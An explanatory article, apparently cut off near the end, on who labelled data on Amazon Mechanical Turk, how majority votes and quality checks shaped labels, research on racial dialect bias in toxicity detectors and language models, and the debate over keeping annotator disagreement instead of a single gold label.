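# Annotator demographics and bias in crowdsourced labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk

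## Who worked on Mechanical Turk, and how did their answers become training labels?

Software that detects abusive language learns from examples that people, called annotators, have judged. Each judgement is called a label. Researchers use "toxicity" as an umbrella term for hateful, abusive or offensive language, though each dataset defines it differently. Many researchers found their annotators on online marketplaces that pay by the task, whose workers are called crowdworkers. People disagree about what is offensive, partly because of who they are and what they believe. The make-up of a workforce can therefore affect the labels and any model trained on them. Research on racial bias in toxicity labels drew attention to this problem, which also arises with chatbots, because companies train them on people's choices between answers.

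The best known of these marketplaces was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which Amazon opened in 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Amazon stopped admitting new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed the service permanently on 30 September. The closure also removed MTurk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for labelling machine-learning data. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* noted that by then AI laboratories tended to use specialist firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI.

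### How a labelling job ran

Customers, whom Amazon called requesters, broke their work into Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. Each HIT was a single, self-contained, paid question, such as whether a post was offensive. By default, any active worker could take one. Requesters could restrict who was eligible by requiring qualifications. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* listed the common ones as the number of HITs a worker had completed successfully, the percentage approved, the worker's country or US state, and "Masters" status, which Amazon awarded for sustained good performance. For tasks with potentially offensive content, Amazon recommended a further qualification, open to adults who had said they were willing to see such content. Jobs that followed this advice drew their annotators only from people who had opted in, and the people whom slurs hurt most had a reason not to.

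After a worker submitted an answer, the requester had thirty days to approve it and pay, or to reject it. Amazon took no part in that decision, according to its *FAQs*. For labelling work, requesters typically gave the same item to several workers and merged their answers into one.

### The workforce

Amazon did not publish demographics, so the figures come from researchers who posted surveys as paid tasks. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports on a survey that was posted every fifteen minutes from March 2015 to July 2017, paid five cents per response, and was answered by 39,461 different workers. Three quarters lived in the United States and 16% in India. Indian workers were more likely than others to answer the survey, and after correcting for this, their estimated share was 10% to 14%. Americans made up about 45% of respondents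 at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight UTC, so the hour a task was posted affected who did the labelling unless the requester restricted the country.

Difallah and colleagues did not ask about race or education, but Pew Research Center asked workers in the United States about both for *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* and compared their answers with census data on employed adults.

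| | MTurk workers | US comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born after 1980 | 60% (all countries) | 40% of working-age adults | Difallah and colleagues |
| Aged 49 or under | 88% | 66% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |
| Median household income | about $47,000 | about $57,000 | Difallah and colleagues |
| College degree | 51% | 36% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |
| White | 77% | 65% of employed adults | Pew Research Center |

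The numbers of men and women were close to equal in both surveys, although women made up 55% of the American workers surveyed by Difallah and colleagues. Pew Research Center's numbers come from 3,370 people who chose to respond. Pew did not weight the responses or give a margin of error, since nobody had a reliable benchmark for the whole workforce.

Sources disagree on the racial makeup of MTurk workers. CloudResearch, a company that recruits research participants, reported in its 2020 figures that MTurk's racial composition mirrored the country's. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 1,077 American workers in April 2019, found white and Hispanic shares near the national ones but a lower Black share, at 6.2%. Samples on MTurk varied, so the safest conclusion is that Black workers were underrepresented in at least some of them. If a requester drew panels of five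 workers at random from a pool that was 6.2% Black, 73% of the panels would contain no Black annotator.

Evidence on politics is thinner. The average MTurk user leaned more Democratic than the average American adult, according to *Trust over repeated interactions*. In a sample of 330 from November 2017, *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* counted 43.9% Democrats, 29.0% independents and 15.5% Republicans. (With the "other" category the published percentages add up to 104, so they are approximate.)

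Social scientists have often found these imbalances tolerable. *Demographic and Political Composition of MTurk* compared MTurk respondents with population-based samples and found that most differences in their answers shrank considerably after controlling for about nine variables. Researchers who have recorded those variables can make the same adjustment, but a majority vote among anonymous workers doesn't adjust for them, so the raw make-up of the pool matters for labels.

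### A large register and a small core

Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers. Difallah and colleagues estimated the actual number using a method ecologists use to count animals. Their survey reached 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, with 593 people appearing in both months. If all workers were equally likely to respond, the total would be 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,400. But very active workers tend to appear in both samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. After allowing for unequal activity, Difallah and colleagues estimated that there were about 178,800 workers over the 28 months, with only about 2,450 available at any given moment. About half of the workers left within 400 days.

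*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) counted workers directly from the records of TurkPrime, a service that helps researchers run studies on MTurk. It found 250,810 people who had completed at least one task through the service, and 80,000 to 85,000 active Americans a year. The most active 5.7% of workers, fewer than 5,000 people, completed 42.2% of the tasks, while the 72.4% who had done fewer than a thousand tasks completed 12.3%. These records cover research studies, and commercial labelling may have been split differently.

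The concentration complicates the table above, because demographic surveys count each worker once, however many labels they produced. A quarter of Pew's respondents earned all or most of their income on MTurk, and 32% of that group had a college degree, compared with 58% of workers with other substantial income. If the busiest annotators resembled this group, the typical label came from someone less educated than the typical worker.

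### From several answers to one label

An example's gold label is the answer that the dataset treats as correct, and the simplest way to produce one is a majority vote. Amazon built a version of this into Mechanical Turk. In an example from Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, three workers each answer four short questions. On the first, two write "coat" and one writes "sweater", so "coat" becomes the agreed answer with a score of 66%. The software then scored each worker by how often they gave the agreed answer, counting only questions that had one. The worker who wrote "sweater" scored 66%. A requester could have the system automatically reject a worker's submission if this score fell below a chosen threshold.

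Researchers also report annotator agreement for a dataset as a whole, often as a sign of its quality. Raw agreement can mislead when most examples are harmless. Two annotators who each mark a random 10% of posts as offensive will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which gives those two annotators a score of zero.

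A requester could also check workers against an answer key. Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies* describes a system in which the requester supplied the right answers to some questions in advance, and the system could reject anyone who scored too low on them. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* gives the example of a moderation job in which workers screen twenty photos for "inappropriate content". Five of the photos have known answers, and if a worker misses more than one of them, that worker's answers don't count in the vote on the other fifteen.

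A worker who failed such a check could lose more than one payment. Turkopticon (2014), an organisation of MTurk workers, warned academics that a rejection stayed on a worker's record and could drop them below the threshold for other jobs. According to Robinson and colleagues, most researchers required a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks, and the second condition alone shut out close to 35% of workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who earned a living on the platform and later organised for Turkopticon, lists mass rejections of finished work among the platform's recurring problems. Workers who risked rejection had good reason to give the answer that others would probably give.

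Scoring workers by how often they agree with others makes sense for a question such as whether a photo contains a dog, since a worker who keeps differing from everyone else is probably clicking at random. But when workers judge whether a post is offensive, a careful worker may differ because they know the post's dialect or belong to the group it insults, and they get the same agreement score as a careless worker would.

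### A worked example

Suppose that a fifth of the pool finds a certain post offensive with probability 0.9, and that everyone else does so with probability 0.2. A worker drawn at random then votes "offensive" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The chance that at least three out of five random workers vote that way is

10(0.34)³(0.66)² + 5(0.34)⁴(0.66) + (0.34)⁵ ≈ 0.22.

Five workers from the first group would produce an "offensive" majority 99% of the time, and five from the second about 6% of the time. Although everyone in the example is honest and attentive, the gold label depends on who happened to accept the task. Hiring more workers makes the smaller group's view less likely to become the label. With eleven random workers, the chance of an "offensive" majority drops to 13%, because a larger panel tends to match the pool more closely, and only 34% of the pool's answers are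 "offensive".

A quality check can skew the result further. Suppose a requester uses Amazon's pass mark of four known answers out of five. Two of the five are posts of this same disputed kind, which the requester has marked as harmless in the answer key, and every worker gets the other three right. Members of the first group then pass 19% of the time, while the rest pass 96% of the time. The first group falls from 20% of the pool to under 5% of the workers who pass, and the chance of an "offensive" majority falls from 22% to about 9%. The rate at which two random workers agree about the post rises from 55% to 64%, which by the usual measure counts as an improvement in the data.

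Requesters seldom published their answer keys, so it is hard to say how often real keys contained disputed items. People also disagree about whether a disputed post should have a single correct label.

### What dataset papers record

Checking a published dataset for this effect requires knowing who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages and found no report of annotator demographics for 78 of them (58%). Dataset makers disclosed age and gender most often, for 33 datasets each, and political leanings for only three.

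Wang and colleagues also recorded how the makers settled disagreements between annotators. The most common method was majority vote, used for 48 datasets. For 27, the makers brought in additional annotators, and for eight they held meetings to discuss the differences. For nine, they discarded disputed items. That rule would remove the post in the example above 87% of the time, because five randomly chosen workers all agree about it only 13% of the time. For 69 datasets, the reviewers could not establish what quality checks, if any, the makers had applied. Wang and colleagues classed only 29 of the datasets as crowdsourced, so their figures describe practices across the field and are weak evidence about MTurk in particular.

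### Answers that came from a language model

Even full demographic records help only if the workers wrote the answers themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested whether they did, around 1 June 2023, by paying MTurk workers a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal. They received 46 usable summaries from 44 workers. To detect machine-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold.

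The researchers had also logged keystrokes, which let them partly check the classifier. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it classified ten as synthetic, which fits workers pasting from a chatbot. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence intervals around the two estimates run from 20% to 61%.

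Chatbot use is a problem for research on annotator identity because a label may be recorded with a worker's age, race and politics but reflect a model's judgement. If workers of every background consult the same chatbot, their answers converge, and a study of group differences will underestimate them. Agreement scores would not reveal the practice and might even make these workers look more reliable.

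It is uncertain how much workers used chatbots for labelling. Writing a hundred-word summary is tedious and a chatbot does it in seconds, but ticking "offensive" takes hardly any effort, so workers had less reason to use a chatbot for it. Veselovsky and colleagues left open whether their result applies to tasks less suited to language models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so workers who labelled the toxicity datasets of the 2010s could not have used it, and the doubt mainly concerns labels and preference ratings from 2023 onwards.

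## Did annotators cause the racial bias in toxicity detectors?

Any bias in the labels of the 2010s toxicity datasets came from the annotators, their instructions or the posts they labeled. The best-studied case concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. Detectors trained on these datasets flagged AAE much more often than other English. Annotators contributed to that, but how researchers collected the posts probably mattered a great deal too, and the published experiments do not cleanly separate the two causes.

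### Dialect and the label "offensive"

The central study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), examined two sets of tweets then in wide use. The smaller set came from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech, and at least three workers labeled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The larger set came from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018), for which five workers labeled each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. Sap and colleagues used a version with about 100,000 tweets.

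Both teams hired annotators for these labels through CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a rival marketplace to MTurk. Only a later experiment by Sap and colleagues used MTurk.

Twitter accounts don't usually state a person's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from the words in each tweet. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to census data on race and about 60 million tweets with known locations. It gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE and the probability that it is in "white-aligned" English. The AAE probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). About 18% of the variation in the "offensive" label therefore goes along with inferred dialect (r²). The correlations were much weaker for the most serious labels, "hate speech" (r = −0.06) and "hateful" (r =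 0.14), than for the milder ones, which a tweet can get for a single swear word.

Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each dataset and measured its false positive rate, the share of harmless examples that a model wrongly flags. The network trained on the smaller dataset flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The network trained on the larger dataset wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

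These error rates treat the workers' labels as correct. If the workers labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the network did too, the network's answer counted as correct. The 46.3% therefore measures how often the network labeled tweets offensive when the workers had not, and does not measure the workers' own mistakes.

The same network was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), despite its many false positives on AAE tweets. This is possible only if harmless AAE tweets were rare in the data. The network misclassified 5.7% of the AAE test tweets, so false positives made up at most that share. They also made up 46.3% of the AAE tweets not labelled offensive, so at most about 12% (0.057 / 0.463) of the AAE tweets had any label other than "offensive". With so few harmless examples, a network has little chance to learn what harmless AAE looks like.

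The bias carried over to tweets from other sources. In a corpus sorted by inferred dialect, the network trained on the smaller dataset gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was narrower for tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, where the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

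### Telling workers about the dialect

To test whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect, Sap and colleagues had MTurk workers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Three separate groups of workers each gave five ratings per tweet. One group saw only the tweet, one also saw its inferred dialect, and one also saw the author's likely race. Adding this information is called priming. Workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For AAE tweets, the "yes" answers were as follows.

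| What workers saw | Number of workers | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of priming led to a statistically significant drop in workers' ratings of how offensive a text could be to anyone, but only race priming did so for ratings of how offensive the workers themselves found it.

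The primed groups received more than a label, however. Their instructions said that a reclaimed spelling of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" were "considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people used them. The race version included pre-answered examples that marked posts by Black authors containing these words as not toxic. The task page also warned workers that their access to future tasks might be limited if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Workers may have given lower ratings because they understood the tweets better, or because they did what the instructions implied they should.

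With the dialect label, "yes" answers fell by 9.4 points when workers were asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, but by only 3.7 when they were asked whether it offended them. This difference points towards compliance, because a worker who learns that Black speakers use a word harmlessly has a reason to stop taking offence but little reason to conclude that nobody else could be offended. The evidence is weak, since workers may have taken "anyone" to mean any reasonable reader. Sap and colleagues raised the related possibility that some workers answered to avoid seeming prejudiced. A fourth group that saw the dialect label without the sentence about harmless words would have helped settle the matter, as would checking whether primed workers still flagged truly abusive AAE tweets.

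On either reading, annotators labeled the same tweets differently when the task page changed, so the original labels depended partly on how the job was set up. Sap and colleagues did not train a network on the primed labels, so the experiment does not show how much fairer such a network would have been.

### Annotators' beliefs and race

If insensitive annotators caused the problem, some kinds of annotators should have rated AAE more harshly than others. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, looked for such differences in two studies. In the first, 641 MTurk workers rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swear words, with no overlap.

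Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.574, about a third of the variation in ratings). The same scale barely predicted who rated AAE posts as more racist (r = 0.089, under 1% of the variation), and no belief or identity significantly predicted who found them offensive.

White and Black workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations), contrary to what the researchers had expected. But only 13% of the workers were Black, and by a standard approximation the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.37. The study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one it found for anti-Black posts, which Black workers rated 0.30 standard deviations more offensive. The AAE posts also contained no swear words or slurs, which are the words most likely to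 divide people.

The second study, which was closer to a real labelling job, had 173 annotators and 571 posts. Of these posts, 270 were AAE tweets from the larger Twitter dataset, including those with swear words. Two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist, and the effect on racism ratings was larger for posts containing the reclaimed spelling of the n-word. The annotators' race again made no significant difference.

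The evidence that annotators' beliefs shape their labels is strong for racist posts and modest for AAE. Later writers do not always make this distinction. For example, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) attributes the bias against AAE partly to who does the labelling and cites these studies, without mentioning that they found a smaller effect for AAE.

Founta and colleagues report that 48% of the larger dataset's annotators came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, while American workers labelled the smaller dataset. Inferred dialect correlated with the labels to a similar degree in both datasets, so American racial attitudes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some annotators may not have known the dialect.

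### Perspective API

Researchers have found the same pattern in Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Sap and colleagues showed that it scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

*Annotators with Attitudes* includes a pilot test of whose judgements Perspective's scores resemble. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The p-value for the difference was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For AAE posts, the scores matched white annotators' ratings slightly more closely than Black annotators' (p = 0.07). Neither result is strong evidence, because the pilot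 compared many pairs of groups and some differences this size would turn up by chance. There was stronger statistical evidence that Perspective's scores more closely matched the ratings of women and of people who believe in one "correct" English.

The cause of Perspective's bias may never be known. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They concluded that because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, what instructions they received or which text they labeled, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these explains why it over-flags AAE. The service is due to run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its influence will last longer because AI developers have used it to remove "toxic" text from language models' training data. If it over-flagged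 AAE, this filtering left less of the dialect in that data.

Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the smaller Twitter dataset and 0.45 in the larger one, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 tweets drawn at random from the corpus sorted by dialect. Part of the drop is expected, because a random sample contains fewer AAE tweets and fewer toxic ones, but a correlation so close to zero still suggests that the two datasets held an unusual selection of AAE.

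### How the tweets were chosen

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explained in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that Hatebase lists thousands of terms, but people on Twitter used some of them far more than others. Several of the common ones belong to everyday African American English (AAE). Searching for the listed terms therefore brought in many AAE tweets that contained a swear word or a reclaimed slur, and few that didn't.

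The same paper provides a parallel test of the annotator explanation because its five datasets were labeled by different kinds of annotator. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and applied it to tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets containing the same word. The table gives the rate at which each classifier applied a label to AAE users' tweets, divided by the rate for the other group's tweets.

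| Who labelled the data | Label | All tweets | Tweets with the reclaimed n-word | Tweets with "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Researchers (another team) | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Crowdworkers (smaller dataset) | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Crowdworkers (smaller dataset) | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
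| Crowdworkers (larger dataset) | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Crowdworkers (larger dataset) | Hateful | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Even the activists' labels produced a classifier that flagged tweets by users of African American English (AAE) twice as often, so hiring more committed annotators did not remove the gap. The crowdworkers' datasets show the largest gaps, but they also used different labels, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. All five teams found at least some of their tweets through keywords. This shared collection method would explain why such different annotators led to similar results, but so would a bias common to all the annotators.

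Most of the ratios move towards 1 when the tweets share a word, so vocabulary accounts for much of the gap. The reclaimed n-word was fifteen times as common in the AAE users' tweets. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested this more directly by replacing the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones. A classifier trained on the smaller dataset called 96% of the original tweets offensive, but only 64% of the edited versions. Four features of AAE grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions, made little difference. Only 78% of a hand-checked sample of the edited tweets had lost every swear word and kept their meaning, so the true effect of vocabulary may be larger.

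Sap and colleagues checked whether any single word accounted for their correlations by removing the tweets that contained it, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the larger dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the reclaimed n-word. This test can't rule out the combined effect of many words.

Inferred dialect is also an imperfect stand-in for race. In the survey of Twitter users, its correlation with being Black was only 0.21. The dialect model relies on word frequencies, so some of the words that make a tweet look like AAE may also lead annotators to call it offensive.

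Calling the remaining gap bias assumes, as Sap and colleagues did in a footnote, that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. A detector that flags more AAE tweets could be correct if "offensive" just means "contains profanity". But if it means "likely to hurt someone", flagging a friendly greeting is an error, however many annotators agreed with it. Pairs like the two "yesterday" sentences avoid this problem because they keep the meaning the same. Statistical controls also help. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools while controlling for grammar, vocabulary and meaning, and still found bias against AAE expressions in most of them.

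### Newer detectors and language models

Large language models have since taken over much of the work of the classifiers in these studies. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how well such systems' judgments match those of the people a post is about. They recruited 828 Americans through Prolific, another crowdwork platform, to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. Posts about Asian people were the main exception.

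Perspective matched the members' labels on 58.6% of 669 test posts, OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, on 69.7%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset counted as toxic, so a program that labeled every post non-toxic would have scored around 60%. A small Llama model that the team trained on members' labels reached 75.2%. That score is weak evidence for the value of choosing the right annotators, because the same model scored 74.9%, or about two posts fewer, when trained on a majority vote of members and outsiders. Training on outsiders' labels alone gave 72.3%.

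*ModelCitizens* does not test dialect, because its posts are machine-written statements about groups. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested dialect directly and found that toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, scored AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

Tests from 2026 have examined language models in roles other than moderation, so they don't show how social media platforms' current moderation systems treat AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models favoured standard English continuations even after a passage in AAE. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", whereas swear words had the most effect on the older classifiers.

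In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated AAE tweets as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive than standard English ones. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias, whereas naming it to MTurk workers in 2019 had reduced it. Those workers had also read that certain words are harmless in AAE, which may explain the difference, but people and language models could also respond differently to dialect labels.

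## Should annotators' disagreement be reduced to one correct answer?

A detector's false positive rate depends on which label counts as correct, and annotators often disagree on the label. A single correct label makes sense when annotators apply a fixed rule, but when they give their own opinions, merging their answers discards much of what the dataset could have recorded. Part of the dispute over using a single label arises because dataset makers have collected opinions and then treated the majority's view as fact.

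### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may give different labels because they were careless, understood the instructions differently, read an ambiguous text in different ways, or have different values. Adding annotators helps with carelessness if their mistakes are random. If each of five annotators independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Unclear instructions need better guidelines, because additional annotators would still have to guess what the requester meant. Guidelines can also say how to label an ambiguous text, and extra context sometimes settles its meaning. If annotators differ in their values, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. Guidelines can get them to give the same label, but they will still disagree about the text.

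The labels alone are rarely enough to identify the cause of a disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that individual annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If those inconsistencies are random, two people with identical views would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with themselves, so a fair amount of disagreement can arise without any difference in values.

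### The case for keeping every label

Perspectivism is the view that differing judgements should stay in the data. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two versions in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivism means collecting labels from many people, even if a vote or a discussion then merges them into one. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels while training or testing a model.

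Critics of gold labels argue mainly that some questions have no single true answer, so a gold label misrepresents them. They add that majority voting presents the larger group's opinion as objective fact, and that disagreement is useful because it identifies borderline cases. They extend the argument to medicine, where one study of ovarian tumour slides found a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.25. However, a tumour has a grade whether or not pathologists agree on it, so their disagreement is a reason to distrust the majority but doesn't mean that several answers are true.

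Perspectivists also want to change how researchers test models. If three of five people find a post offensive, a model that calls it harmless gets no credit against the gold label, although it agrees with two of them. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes two alternatives. Researchers can compare the model's probabilities with the actual split of answers, or score its predictions against each person's labels and average the results. In a 2021 competition that used the first method, models that took account of disagreement came closest to the real split in nearly all cases. The paper opposes removing disputed examples, which raises scores by making the task look easier than it is.

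In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) call the loss of differing views "perspectival homogenization" and consider it an ethical and epistemic risk, particularly for marginalised groups.

Researchers have been slower to put perspectivism into practice than to argue for it. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) surveyed 37 publications, almost all from 2020 or later. More than half of the datasets concerned hate speech or other undesirable language, and they found little work on perspectivist testing.

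### The case for one label

A moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators disagree about it. Users can also reasonably expect a platform to treat identical posts the same way. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that social media companies moderate according to detailed policies and need training data that follows them. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

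People can also read a written rule and object to it. When annotators disagree about how to apply a rule, either someone has misapplied it or the rule has a gap. The dataset's makers can correct either problem, but they can't correct a difference of opinion.

Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. They use the term descriptive annotation for asking people for their own judgement. To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Fleiss' kappa, used in the table below, is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators.

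| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own opinions, which suggests that they were giving their own opinions too. If so, a dataset maker who supplies a brief definition and takes a majority vote gets neither a survey of opinion nor labels that follow a consistent rule, which Röttger and colleagues call an undesirable middle ground.

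The experiment also suggests that carelessness was a minor cause. Because the groups were random, annotators in the first two were probably no more careless by nature than those with detailed guidelines, who disagreed only about 6% of the time. (Detailed guidelines may have made people concentrate harder, so this is not certain.)

High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rule, but not that the rule was good. Annotators told to label every reclaimed slur offensive could agree just as often as annotators told to label every one harmless. Guidelines also don't cover every case, so annotators use their own judgement where there are gaps. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing it with the label. This would help show whether two annotators disagreed about the post or applied different guidelines.

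### Where the two sides conflict

Whether to reduce annotators' disagreement to one answer depends largely on the dataset's purpose. A researcher studying how people judge a slur needs their individual answers, while a team enforcing a written policy needs consistent labels. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself, and Frenda and colleagues place perspectivism within the first, descriptive approach. Weak perspectivism still allows a single label if many people contributed to it.

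The two sides conflict over who chooses the rule and how to test the system. Whoever writes the guidelines selects one belief to enforce, and this may rule out the views of people who had no part in writing them before annotation begins. A platform that checks its system only against its own policy will not discover which users think the policy is wrong. It could enforce one rule and collect individual judgements separately to find out.

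Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean*, objects that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A label may sincerely report an annotator's reaction to a post, but that reaction depends partly on the annotator, who may have been tired, hungry or worried. Valette also objects on ethical grounds that keeping workers' labels does nothing about repetitive, poorly paid and sometimes distressing work, and that bad conditions may cause some of the variation in labels. Valette would rather have skilled people build and analyse collections of text, such as all the tweets of a habitual author of hate speech, than have annotators judge hateful tweets one by one.

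Other researchers accept part of this. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues had already listed separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and Xu and Jurgens cite Valette when they include poor working conditions among the causes of disagreement. Frenda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: checking how stable each annotator's answers are. A tired annotator is more likely to contradict earlier answers than one with a settled view.

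If a requester asks "Do you find this offensive?", a sincere answer is correct. But a sincere answer about whether a post breaks a rule can be wrong, so Valette's objection holds for that kind of question. The complaint about working conditions holds for both kinds, since keeping annotators' individual labels in a dataset doesn't raise their pay.

### Three ways to learn from a split vote

Suppose annotators A, B and C call a post offensive, while D and E call it harmless. A majority vote labels the post "offensive", and a model trained on that label learns the same thing it would have learned if all five had agreed.

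One alternative is to train on the distribution of labels, here 60% offensive and 40% harmless. The model reads the post and gives a probability *q* that it is offensive. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss:

−0.6 ln(*q*) − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

and adjusts the model to reduce it. The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* = 0.6. A model that is 99% sure the post is offensive gets a penalty of 1.85. With the gold label, the penalty would be −ln(*q*), which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1, so training would push the model towards certainty. A simple way to get the same effect as the distribution is to put five copies of the post in the training data, three labelled offensive and two harmless.

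This method does not record who disagreed. It also assumes that the split among five people matches the split in the population. But by a standard calculation, a three-to-two vote is compatible with about 23% to 88% of the population finding the post offensive.

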